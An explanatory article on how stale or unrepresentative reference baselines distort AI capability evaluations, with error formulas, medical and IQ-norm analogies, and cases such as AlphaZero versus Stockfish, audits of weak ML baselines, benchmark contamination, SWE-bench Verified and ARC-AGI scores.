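# Outdated and unrepresentative baselines in AI capability evaluations

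## What a reference baseline is and how a wrong one biases the result

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, for instance whether it can repair faulty software or reach a diagnosis from a case history. Developers run these tests to show progress, buyers to decide whether a system can take over a piece of work, and governments to judge whether it is dangerous. Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so anyone can run another system on the same tasks and compare the scores.

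A score is nearly useless without a baseline to compare it with. Suppose a system solves 75% of the tasks on a benchmark. If the tasks are yes-or-no questions, random guessing would solve about 50%. The same 75% is a poor result if first-year students solve 95%, and an extraordinary one if the best specialists in the field solve 30%.

A reference baseline is the performance, group, condition or period with which an evaluator compares an AI system's result. Evaluators need this comparison to turn a score into a finding. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) count baselines among the elements of an evaluation, alongside the metric (the function that turns a system's output into a number), and describe them as reference points for comparing systems or approaches. If the baseline is wrong, the reported difference between it and the AI system's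 result can be wrong too, even when the tasks are clean and the scoring is careful.

### Kinds of baseline

Evaluators take their baselines from roughly five places.

- Another system. The evaluator runs the new model and an older or rival one on the same tasks and reports the gap.
- People. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the tasks that the AI system also attempted.
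- A control group. Here the AI system is a tool and not a competitor. One group works with it, another works without it, and the difference between them is the uplift.
- An earlier period. An economist compares hiring after the release of an AI product with hiring before it. The stretch of time whose level or growth rate serves as "normal" is the reference period.
- A fixed date. An evaluator can decide that every new model, whenever it appears, goes up against what people could do with the tools of 2021. That is a pre-AI baseline. A post-AI baseline includes the AI models already available when the new one arrives, so it moves with each release.

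The effect of an AI system is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the system. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the baseline stands in for it. For example, if a hospital adopted a diagnostic program in March, nobody can observe what would have happened there that month without the program.

The best substitute is a randomised trial, in which investigators randomly assign people from one pool to a treatment group or a control group. Gelband (1983), in *The Impact of Randomized Clinical Trials on Health Policy and Medical Practice*, a background paper for the US Congress, explains that random assignment prevents investigators from steering healthier patients into one group, knowingly or not. They can therefore attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment, after allowing for chance differences between the groups. Gelband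 also finds a control group in the Book of Daniel, where Daniel and three companions lived on pulses and water for ten days and then looked better fed than the youths who ate the king's meat. But Daniel had asked for the diet himself, so the groups were not randomly assigned, and the four may have been healthier to begin with.

A comparison with a published human score, or with last year's model, has no such safeguard. Its quality depends on how well it matches the target comparison, meaning the one that the claim or decision requires, even if nobody has made it. A stale baseline fails because its date no longer matches the target comparison. An unrepresentative baseline comes from people, systems, conditions or periods that differ systematically from those the claim is about. A baseline can easily be both stale and unrepresentative.

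### The size of the error

Let Y be the new system's result, B_ref the baseline that the evaluator used, and B_target the one that the claim needed. Then:

measured effect = Y − B_ref

effect in the target comparison = Y − B_target

error = (Y − B_ref) − (Y − B_target) = B_target − B_ref

In a hypothetical example, professionals solved 40% of a benchmark's tasks in 2023 and solve 60% today, with tools that everyone in the trade now has. A new system solves 75%. Comparing it with the 2023 figure gives a gain of 35 percentage points, but the gain over today's professionals is only 15. The outdated baseline overstates the gain by 20 points, more than half of the reported figure.

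Y does not appear in the last line, so testing the system more carefully does not reduce the error. Ten thousand extra tasks would narrow the margin of error around the estimated 35-point lead but leave the estimate 20 points too high, because a confidence interval accounts for sampling error and not for the choice of baseline. The error is also the same for every system scored against that baseline. If a rival solves 70% of the tasks, its lead over professionals is inflated by 20 points too, but the 5-point gap between the two systems is still correct. A leaderboard can therefore rank systems correctly and still give the wrong margin between each system and humans.

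The error can also be negative. Suppose the claim is about ordinary professionals, who solve 60%, but the evaluator recruits winners of a national contest, who solve 90%. A system that solves 75% would be reported as 15 points behind people, although it is 15 points ahead of ordinary professionals. The error is 60 − 90 = −30 points, enough to reverse the conclusion. In a field where people are improving, an old baseline makes a new system look better by comparison, and an elite comparison group makes it look worse. These errors can cancel, so an old figure from an unusually strong group may be right by accident.

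Claims about speed usually take the form of a ratio, and there the error multiplies. If T_ref is the time a task took in the baseline, T_target the time in the right comparison and T_new the time with the new system, then:

reported speed-up ÷ speed-up in the target comparison = (T_ref ÷ T_new) ÷ (T_target ÷ T_new) = T_ref ÷ T_target

Suppose a job took ten hours with 2023 tools, takes four with today's tools, and takes two with the new system. The speed-up is fivefold against the 2023 baseline but twofold against today's, so reporting the fivefold figure as the current speed-up overstates it by a factor of 2.5. That factor is the ratio of the two baseline times, ten hours to four, so it again doesn't depend on the new system's time.

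### Baselines that drift

A baseline becomes outdated because what it measures keeps changing. If the true value rises by g points a year and the measurement is a years old, B_target is about B_ref + g × a, so the error is about g × a. For ratios, the drift compounds. For example, if ordinary tools cut the time for a job by 20% a year, a two-year-old baseline overstates a speed-up by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.8², or about 1.56.

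Psychologists have worked with the first of these formulas for decades, because an IQ score is a comparison. A test's publisher gives it to a sample of the population, sets the sample's average at 100, and scores later test-takers against that sample. The sample's results are called the test's norms. Over the twentieth century people got better at the tests, a trend known as the Flynn effect. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* puts the rise at about two to four points a decade worldwide. Someone who takes a test with old norms is therefore compared with people who did worse on it than today's population would, and the score comes out too high.

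The effect is plain when a test's norms change. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* follows pupils in special education across nine American school districts. Children whose second test had newer norms than their first lost a substantial number of points, while those who took the same edition twice gained very slightly. A school that compared only a child's two scores might have concluded that its support was failing.

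In the United States, the correction can determine whether a state may execute someone. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that states may not execute people with an intellectual disability, and the diagnosis rests in part on an IQ about two standard deviations below average, or around 70. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) explains that professional guidelines call for subtracting 0.3 points for each year since the publisher collected the norms. This is g × a with g fixed at 0.3. The fourth edition of the main adult test, the WAIS-IV, had norms from 2007 and 2008, so its scores were about five points too high by the time its successor appeared in 2024.

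But g can also become outdated. Winter and colleagues gave 186 people aged 16 to 90 both the fourth and the fifth edition, in varying order and about four weeks apart. (A study like this, which measures an old and a new baseline under the same conditions, is called a bridge study.) They found a drift of 1.2 points a decade instead of 3, and a sample of 98 sixteen-year-olds who took the fifth edition and the children's test gave the same rate. If a defendant scored 73 on norms sixteen years old, the standard correction would lower the score to about 68, but the newer rate would lower it only to about 71. The first score is below 70 and the second is above it, though the samples are small and courts and clinicians consider more than this one number.

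An average rate can also be wrong for people near the legal line. Winter and colleagues cite a study by Platt and colleagues of more than 10,000 American adolescents, in which scores rose by about 3.5 points a decade among those with an IQ above 130 and fell by 4.9 among those below 70. That study used a single type of puzzle, so the result may not hold for full IQ tests. If it does, the standard correction adjusts scores near the legal line in the wrong direction.

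All of this concerns a population that changes slowly, but tools can change suddenly. If professionals in the invented example went from 40% to 60% over three years, the average drift is nearly 7 points a year, but the whole increase may have come in one month with one product. In that case, a baseline from the week before the release is 20 points too low, while one from the week after is still accurate. With software, which releases a baseline predates often matters more than how many years old it is.

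### The wrong mix of people

A baseline can be brand new and still describe the wrong crowd. Suppose a population falls into subgroups, where subgroup k scores b_k, makes up a share w_k of the baseline sample and a share v_k of the people the claim is about. Then B_ref is the sum of w_k × b_k, B_target is the sum of v_k × b_k, and:

error = sum over all subgroups of (v_k − w_k) × b_k

Suppose experienced engineers solve 80% of some tasks and beginners solve 30%. The evaluator recruits whoever is available and gets one experienced engineer for every four beginners, which gives a human baseline of 40%. In the firms that will use the system, 60% of engineers are experienced, so the baseline should be 60% (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%). The error is 20 points, as before, even though the baseline is not out of date.

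An evaluator who has published the subgroup scores can correct this bias by reweighting them to the target shares. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, recommends a similar adjustment to an older estimate of a drug's effect when that effect varies with age, sex or severity in a known way and the new patients differ on those traits. Reweighting can't correct for a subgroup that is missing from the sample, since there is no b_k to reweight, and it covers only recorded traits.

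It also matters whether a result is reported as a difference or a ratio. FDA notes that when groups differ in how often the bad outcome occurs, relative measures tend to vary less than absolute ones. For example, a tool that catches a quarter of all mistakes prevents 10 per hundred tasks for people who make 40, but only 2 for people who make 8. If a study samples the first group, "a quarter fewer mistakes" might also hold elsewhere even though "ten fewer" describes only the sample, unless people elsewhere already have a tool that catches the same mistakes.

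### Starting from a bad month

People tend to bring in a remedy just after things have gone badly, and this causes an error even when the baseline is recent, accurate and about the right people. Suppose a support desk averages 100 complaints a month but gets 140 in March. The manager then installs an AI system, and the desk gets 116 complaints in April. Compared with March, the system appears to have reduced complaints by 24.

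Part of what made March so bad was luck, and luck does not carry over. Write μ for the long-run average, x for the unusual month and ρ for the correlation between one month and the next. If months vary by about the same amount throughout, the best forecast for the following month is μ + ρ(x − μ), and so:

expected change without any effect = −(1 − ρ)(x − μ)

With μ = 100, x = 140 and ρ = 0.4, the forecast for April is 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 116, so the expected change is −0.6 × 40 = −24 even though the system did nothing. The manager used B_ref = 140, but B_target was 116. The expected fall would be zero if ρ were 1 and the full 40 complaints if ρ were 0.

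This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described in 1886 using the heights of parents and their grown children. When the two measurements have different standard deviations, the slope of the forecast is ρ times the ratio of the second standard deviation to the first. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives an example in which parents and children both average 68.2 inches, with standard deviations of 2 inches for parents and 2.8 for children. The correlation is 0.5, so the slope is 0.7. Parents who are 70.2 inches tall, one standard deviation above their average, have children who average 69.6 inches, half a standard deviation above the average for children.

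Morton and Torgerson (2003), in *Effect of regression to the mean on decision making in health care*, give road safety as the classic case. After crashes jump in one year, largely by chance, the authorities enforce speed limits more strictly. Crashes then fall, but most of the fall would have happened anyway. They also report that, among women taking osteoporosis medication, more than 80% of those who lost bone in the first year gained bone in the second on the same treatment. A doctor who had switched drugs after the first year would have credited the new drug with the gain.

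*Regression to the mean* (2005) explains that the size of this error depends on how noisy the measure is and on whether somebody picked the starting point because it was extreme. The error can also go the other way, so a system introduced after an exceptionally good month will seem to do harm. Averaging many months into the baseline reduces the error. A comparison group addresses it more directly. A second desk that had an equally bad March and got no AI system should also drop to about 116, and the manager can subtract that drop from the first desk's. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* also suggests looking at periods when nobody introduced anything, to see how far extreme values move back toward the average on their own.

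### Historical controls in medicine

Medicine has unusually direct evidence of how an out-of-date baseline affects results, because doctors have often tested the same treatment with both concurrent and historical controls. In a trial with concurrent controls, the comparison patients receive their care at the same time as the treated patients. In a trial with historical controls, every new patient gets the treatment, and the investigators compare them with patients from earlier records or publications. Historical controls are cheaper, require fewer patients and avoid the discomfort of assigning sick people to treatment at random.

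Sacks, Chalmers and Smith (1982), in *Randomized versus Historical Controls for Clinical Trials*, compared trials of six therapies that investigators had studied with both randomised and historical controls. Of the 56 trials with historical controls, 44 (79%) favoured the therapy, compared with 10 of the 50 randomised trials (20%). Gelband recounts that treated patients fared about the same in both kinds of trial, but historical controls did considerably worse than randomised ones, so in the terms used here, B_ref was too low while Y was fine.

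The 20% figure is also unreliable. Gelband points out that many randomised trials were too small to detect a real benefit, so some of those 40 apparent failures may have been treatments that worked. That weakens the contrast in the vote count, but it does not explain why the historical control patients did worse. When Sacks and colleagues adjusted for known differences in the patients' prognosis, the results changed very little. Reweighting could not correct the bias because most of what separated the old patients from the new ones was not in the records.

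A later study gives the error in percentage points. Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, went through randomised trials in childhood cancer. Before a trial starts, its designers have to write down how well they expect the control group to do, and they usually take this from past results. The study compared that forecast with what the control group went on to do. On average the real controls did 3.8 points better than forecast. Against the real controls, the new treatments showed a mean benefit of 3.2 points, and against the forecast they would have shown 7.0. The difference between those two is 3.8, as the formula requires, and it is more than half of the apparent benefit. (The medians tell a similar story, 2.0 points against 6.5.)

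Individual trials varied widely around the 3.8-point average. Control groups did better than forecast in 34 trials and worse in 12, with differences ranging from 23 points worse to 34 points better. Subtracting 3.8 points therefore can't correct a historical comparison, as Moroz and colleagues say. The forecasts are also somewhat doubtful, because a trial's designers may adjust them for planning reasons, and an adjusted forecast is not quite the historical control that a careful investigator would have picked.

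An old baseline can still support a positive finding if the measured effect is larger than any plausible value of B_target − B_ref. Peto and Pike, in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, allow that historical controls may be enough when a treatment cures almost everyone who would previously have died. In the invented benchmark case, professionals would have had to improve by 35 points since 2023 to erase the new system's lead. They improved by 20, so the system did beat them, but by 15 points rather than 35.

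Drug regulators use the term "constancy assumption" for the assumption that an existing drug's effect today is similar to its effect in past trials. Non-inferiority trials, which try to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin, rely on this assumption. Investigators use them when an effective drug already exists for a serious disease, because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. They estimate the new drug's benefit over placebo by adding the difference between the new and existing drugs, which the trial measures, to the difference between the existing drug and placebo, which comes from trials that may be decades old. If the existing drug's effect has shrunk by five points since those trials, the estimate for the new drug is five points too high.

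The 2016 FDA guidance includes an example about streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Trials had shown that it cut deaths by 2.6 percentage points, or 2.1 on a cautious estimate. The FDA asked for evidence that a newer drug, reteplase, would lose no more than half of that 2.1-point benefit, or 1.05 points, and reteplase met that standard. If better hospital care had meanwhile reduced the benefit of streptokinase to one point, a drug one point worse would have saved nobody, but it could still have passed in a large enough trial. The guidance raises a similar concern about ACE inhibitors for heart failure. They were proven effective when added to diuretics and often digoxin, but beta blockers and spironolactone have since become standard, and nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors still have the same effect when added to those.

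Constancy can fail even when no time has passed since the baseline was measured. *COVID-19 vaccine trials* gives the hypothetical example of a vaccine with an efficacy of 95% over two months and 88% over six. The 95% from a two-month trial would be too high as a baseline for a six-month comparison, even though it was measured correctly.

Duro, Julious and Ren (2022), in *An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews*, examined 236 pooled analyses covering 2,489 placebo-controlled trials and concluded that effects are not constant over time. The newest trial in a series tends to show an effect about 12% smaller than the earlier evidence, though effects shrank with time in only 58.5% of the analyses. The placebo groups tended to improve over the years while the treated groups showed no clear trend, so the baseline changed more often than the treated outcome. Duro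 and colleagues suspect that regression to the mean explains part of the decline, because a first trial with a lucky result is the kind that others follow up.

### Two questions, two baselines

Comparing a new system with what people had before AI is as sensible as comparing it with what people have now, but the two comparisons need different baselines. In the invented example, the system is 35 points better than the old baseline and 15 points better than the current one, because ordinary tools had already contributed 20 points by the time it arrived. The error is to use the baseline for one comparison to answer a question about the other. A buyer makes it by reading "35 points better" and expecting that much improvement in a team that already has the ordinary tools, and a historian of technology makes it by reading "15 points" and concluding that not much has happened since 2023.

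EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European medicines regulator, distinguishes absolute efficacy (being better than placebo or no treatment) from relative efficacy (being no worse than an existing treatment by more than an acceptable amount). A drug can meet the absolute standard and fail the relative one. According to the draft, the scientifically ideal trial compares the new treatment, the existing one and placebo, because it tests both kinds of efficacy at once. This design is often unethical, since some patients would go without a treatment that works. The equivalent AI evaluation, which compares people with no AI, people with the usual tools and people with the new system, usually raises fewer ethical concerns.

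Another design is the add-on trial, in which every patient receives the established therapy and some are randomly assigned to receive the new drug as well. The FDA notes that heart failure treatment developed this way, with each successful drug becoming part of the background therapy in the next drug's trial. This design is the medical equivalent of using a post-AI baseline, and it suits someone deciding whether to add something to what they already use.

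Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide how much small gains add up. Suppose five models appear in succession, and each scores 5 points higher than the one before on the same set of tasks. All five reports can correctly give a gain of 5 points, yet none shows that the fifth model scores 25 points higher than the model before the first. This total hardly matters to a buyer choosing between the fourth and fifth models, but it matters a great deal when the tasks are steps towards a weapon and evaluators want to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline. This is why the choice between pre-AI and post-AI baselines has become a dispute in safety decisions.

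## Outdated rival systems and outdated tests

When the baseline is another program, the new program's developers usually test both. They may have spent months on their own system and an afternoon on its rival, which is enough to bias the result, even unintentionally. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on training programs by trial and error, treats the rival as an experimental control and recommends tuning it with at least as much care and computing power as the new method. Tuning means trying different settings, such as how fast a model learns, and keeping the ones that work best. The textbook also warns that an unfair comparison can make a good method look weak.

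### How a rival ends up too weak

A rival system can be out of date even when its name and design have stayed the same. Liao, Taori and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, an established image-recognition network, in *Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review of 107 surveys of machine-learning evaluation. In 2018 a set of small training tricks raised its accuracy by four percentage points, putting it ahead of newer networks that were meant to improve on it. Anyone who compared a new design with the older ResNet-50 score, copied from earlier papers, would have credited the design with a gain that better training could also produce.

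Leaving a baseline at its default settings has a similar effect. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) applies models built for tables of data to other material, such as sound recordings. Its method beat a simple, untuned classifier by about 41 percentage points on three audio datasets. Against the strongest tuned lightweight baseline, the gains on two of those datasets were 18.7 and 18.0 points, so more than half of the original gain came from the weak baseline.

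Sometimes a rival system scores lower only because its code is worse. Liao and colleagues cite a comparison of three public implementations of the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, in which the best earned an average reward of nearly 2,000 on a standard task and another earned 500. A researcher who used the weaker implementation as a baseline could have reported an improvement with a method no better than the original algorithm.

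Rival systems can also be tested with different amounts of computing power. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) mentions an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one reasoning benchmark. A rival tested on a small fraction of that budget might have scored higher with more computing power.

An evaluation may also leave out the right rival. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) finds that many research papers written by AI systems compare mainly with older or easier baselines. One paper on data cleaning closely resembled an existing method, ShapleyPipe, but did not compare against it.

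### AlphaZero and Stockfish

The best-known dispute about a weak rival comes from chess. In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, had beaten Stockfish 8, a champion among conventional chess programs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. With half a point for each draw, AlphaZero scored 64 out of 100. Chess players convert such a score into a difference on the Elo rating scale:

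rating lead = 400 × log₁₀(share of points won ÷ share of points lost)

For 64 and 36 points, that is about 100 rating points.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the match conditions in a comment that Doggers published in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. The Stockfish version was a year old. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into programming it to decide when to use extra time. Stockfish ran with 64 search threads, more than anyone had tested properly, and its hash table (the memory that stores positions already analysed) was far too small for that many threads. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. He also thought that AlphaZero could have played better with more work.

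By then the newest Stockfish was more than 40 rating points stronger than Stockfish 8 in fast games between the two. If that difference carried over to games against AlphaZero, the use of the older version alone would have accounted for about two fifths of AlphaZero's lead.

DeepMind ran the match again under better conditions. DeepMind (2018) describes 1,000 games with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move, of which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. McGourty (2018) adds in *AlphaZero really is that good* that Stockfish managed its own time and had the configuration it used in the Top Chess Engine Championship. The final score was 574.5 to 425.5, which the formula above converts to a lead of about 52 rating points, roughly half the earlier one.

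That halving is only a rough measure of the earlier error, because both programs had more time to calculate and, as Silver and colleagues note, frequent draws in high-level chess compress the rating scale. The main match still used Stockfish 8, but AlphaZero also won further matches against the newest development version and against a Stockfish with a strong opening book (a store of prepared first moves).

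Hardware was harder to equalise, because AlphaZero ran on specialised chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors. Giving AlphaZero less thinking time partly corrects for this. According to McGourty, AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time and lost only when it had a thirtieth. The critics were therefore right about the margin, but the results still supported the claim that AlphaZero was stronger than the Stockfish of its day. Nobody had tested it against Stockfish 10, which had just come out.

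### Audits of published comparisons

AlphaZero's result held up when DeepMind reran the match. Most published comparisons are never rerun, and when many are checked together, they often hold up less well.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed attempts to use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid motion faster. Conventional solvers approximate these equations on a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster but less accurate answer. The review therefore considered a comparison fair only if the two methods had equal accuracy or equal running time, and if the conventional method was efficient for that equation. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a conventional solver, 60 (79%) failed at least one of these conditions. Three articles reported results against a weaker solver in the abstract and against a stronger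 one later in the text.

McGreivy and Hakim then reran ten of the comparisons with stronger conventional solvers, and the conventional solver won seven. The reported speed-up of one highly cited method fell from 1,000 times to 7. Another method went from 24 times faster than the conventional solver to 10 times slower. The overstatement (T_ref ÷ T_target) is about 140-fold for the first method and 240-fold for the second.

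The ten reruns mostly covered highly cited articles on simple problems, so seven out of ten may not be the rate for the whole field. The 79% also depends on the judgement of two specialists, although they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. Their search ended in April 2023.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from networks, such as molecules or linked web pages. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method had a significantly lower score than another paper had already reported for it.

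To measure how much this matters, Ritzert divides the correction to a method's score by the distance between its reported score and the best known result on that dataset:

share of the distance closed = |reported score − best recorded score for that method| ÷ |reported score − best known result|

If a paper reports a score of 70 for a rival system, but another paper got 80 with the same system and the best known result is 90, replacing 70 with 80 closes half the gap to the best result. Such corrections closed at least half the gap in 38.5% of cases.

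The 67.1% needs careful reading, because a paper with a large table has many chances to include one low score. The share of individual results that are understated is much lower, at most 29.6% for any dataset. Some mismatches may also come from slight differences in test procedures that the software can't always detect.

Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, looked for rivals that should have been there in the first place. They took 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had introduced a deep-learning model (a neural network with many layers). An AI model, Claude Opus 5, then wrote a baseline for each task. Each attempt got one script, at most 30 minutes of running time on ordinary processors, and no pretrained models. The measure of success was:

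baseline strength = (baseline score − trivial score) ÷ (published score − trivial score)

The baseline's median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5%. At that strength, if a trivial predictor, such as one that always answers with the most common category, scored 50 and the published model scored 90, the baseline would score about 88. In 12 of the tasks, the baseline matched or beat the published model.

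These baselines weren't all simple, since 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used a neural-network library. The task documentation often included the published score, so the AI model had access to the score it had to beat, but it did not have the test answers. Reviewers could still reasonably have asked for a comparison with a moderately complicated script that takes half an hour.

### Gains over a starting model

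When developers train a language model, the rival system is often the same model before training. They take an existing model, give it maths problems, reward it for correct answers, and report how far its score rises. If they understate the starting score, the apparent gain increases by the same amount.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers of this kind in 2025. Most of the papers gave starting scores well below those in official releases or standardised evaluations, and in several the trained model did worse than a properly tested starting model. The starting models probably lost points because the prompt had the wrong format, a length limit cut off the answer, or the grading software failed to find the answer in the text.

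One of the seven papers reported that even random rewards raised the score of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The score rose from about 49% to about 70%. Chandak and colleagues replaced the starting score with 64.3%, a figure from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). If the final score was right, the gain shrinks to about 6 points.

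But that subtraction may understate the gain. A better test setup could also have raised the trained model's score, perhaps by the same 15 points, in which case the gain would be real. Outsiders couldn't check this by testing both models in the same way, because the trained models weren't public. The evidence was too weak to support the claims, but that doesn't mean they were false.

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) could go further in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* because they retrained the baseline themselves. The baseline is the standard recipe, which first trains a language model on worked solutions and then applies reinforcement learning. Developers of several newer methods that mix the two stages had reported better results than the standard recipe.

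Two software bugs had weakened the standard baseline in these comparisons. The larger one was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training package. To save memory, the software processes each batch of examples in pieces, and the bug discarded what the model should have learned from every piece after the first. The new methods ran on other software, so the bug didn't affect them. The second bug gave some examples too much weight.

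Fixing both raised the average score after the first stage from 48.3 to 54.0. With reinforcement learning added, the standard recipe reached 57.0 on six maths tests, 3.8 points above the best published score among five newer methods. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 43.7 against 21.5. One of the newer methods still did better on tests outside mathematics, scoring 62.5 against 59.9.

That method, SRFT, also shows that poor tuning can weaken a baseline even without a bug. Its developers had trained the first-stage baseline with a learning rate ten times lower than other groups used. Better settings raised the baseline from 48.3 to 53.8 and cut SRFT's lead over it from 7.6 points to 2.1. Another method, Prefix-RFT, took its weak baseline from an earlier paper. When several papers report that a new approach beats the old one, they may therefore all be relying on the same faulty baseline.

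### Unequal setups at model launches

Two launches in November 2026 show how much the test setup can affect comparisons between rival commercial models, even when both are new. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the score, but the run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

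On the same setup, Astra scored almost 9 points below Claude Fable 5.2, but comparing Astra's 100% from the adapted run with Claude Fable 5.2's 79% would put Astra 21 points ahead. The adapted run legitimately shows what Astra can do with suitable software around it, but comparing the two models on that basis requires a run of Claude Fable 5.2 with software adapted to it.

### How an old test distorts a comparison

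Even a current, well-tuned rival is little help as a baseline if the test no longer measures the difference between it and the system being evaluated. Ageing tests commonly have three faults, which bias estimates in different directions.

Saturation shrinks differences. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and two models both solve 190 of them every time. On the remaining ten, model A solves six and model B nine. Model B is 30 points better on the questions that still separate the two, but the totals are 98% and 99.5%. In general:

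measured gap = share of questions that still separate the models × gap on those questions

Here that is 5% of 30 points, or 1.5 points. The comparison depends on three questions, and a second run could easily change the results on them. A developer would conclude that B is hardly an improvement, and a buyer might conclude that a cheap model has caught up with an expensive one.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) presents GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as the emblematic case of a long-lasting test that is now saturated. People often keep using such tests. By 2023, RealToxicityPrompts, which checks how readily models produce offensive text, could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but it remained in wide use beyond 2024, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026).

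Contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data, inflates scores. Let p be the model's success rate on new questions, c the share of the test it has seen, and m its success rate on those. Then:

score = (1 − c) × p + c × m

inflation = c × (m − p)

A model that would solve 50% of new questions scores 60% if it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. A model that would solve 80% gains only 4 points from memorising the same share, because it would have solved most of those questions anyway.

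The effect on a comparison depends on which models saw the questions. If an older model was finished before the test came out and a newer one trained on web pages that discuss it, only the newer score is inflated, and progress looks faster than it was. If two models that would otherwise score 50% and 80% both memorised the same fifth of the questions, they score 60% and 84%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. Liao and colleagues report that about 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, an image recognition dataset, had duplicates in the training set, and that removing them lowered performance by as much as 14% in relative terms.

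Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that test questions can also leak as close paraphrases, which are harder to find than exact copies. They add that developers can train models on tasks that resemble the test, so a score can rise faster than general ability even if no question leaked.

If a share e of a test's questions have answer keys that reject correct answers, a perfect system scores only 1 − e. With 10% of the keys wrong, models that can solve 50% and 80% of the questions score 45% and 72%, so both look weaker and the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 27. Comparing these scores with an assumed human score of 100% makes the systems look further behind people than they are, because people graded with the same key would lose points too.

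Answer keys can also become outdated. If a question asks who holds some office and the answer has changed, a model with recent knowledge loses a point that an older model gets. This error makes the newer model look worse, whereas contamination usually makes newer models look better.

When scores on a test approach the maximum, the remaining failures may have little to do with ability. Epoch AI describes a question in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong in May 2026. It works as a trick question, probably by accident, and people get it wrong too.

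Total scores don't show which of these faults is present. For instance, newer models soon also scored well on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the broad knowledge test MMLU. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that without the models' answers to individual questions, nobody can tell how much of such a rise in scores comes from ability and how much from contamination.

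### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, for a time one of the most prominent tests of AI programming, had all of these problems. It asks a model to change code to solve real problems from open-source software projects, and automatic tests check whether the change works. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

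The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, but they don't simply cancel out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 15% of the problems have faulty tests that reject correct solutions and accept only something close to the original fix. A model that can solve 75% of the problems, and has seen none of them, passes 75% of the sound 85% and scores about 64%. An equally capable model that has memorised the original fixes for the faulty problems scores about 79%, a 15-point lead that reflects no difference in programming ability.

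A model that scores above 85% in this example must have passed some of the faulty tests, which it could do by memorising the fix or by guessing details that the problem description left out. Small gains near the top of such a benchmark are therefore weak evidence of better programming.

Passing the tests is also easier than writing code that a project would accept. Kapoor and colleagues mention audits of whether maintainers, the people who run a software project, would accept the AI system's solution. If maintainers would reject many solutions that passed, the benchmark overstates how useful a model is in practice, even with clean data and sound tests.

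### How quickly "unsolved" becomes false

An old score can mislead even if the test is still good. The ARC-AGI tests are an extreme case, because each version began as something people could do and AI models mostly couldn't. For the second version, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on the same test.

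The third version became outdated even faster. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, the standard-setup scores were 70.3% for Astra and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. A writer who cited the launch figure that month as the state of AI would have understated it by at least 78 points.

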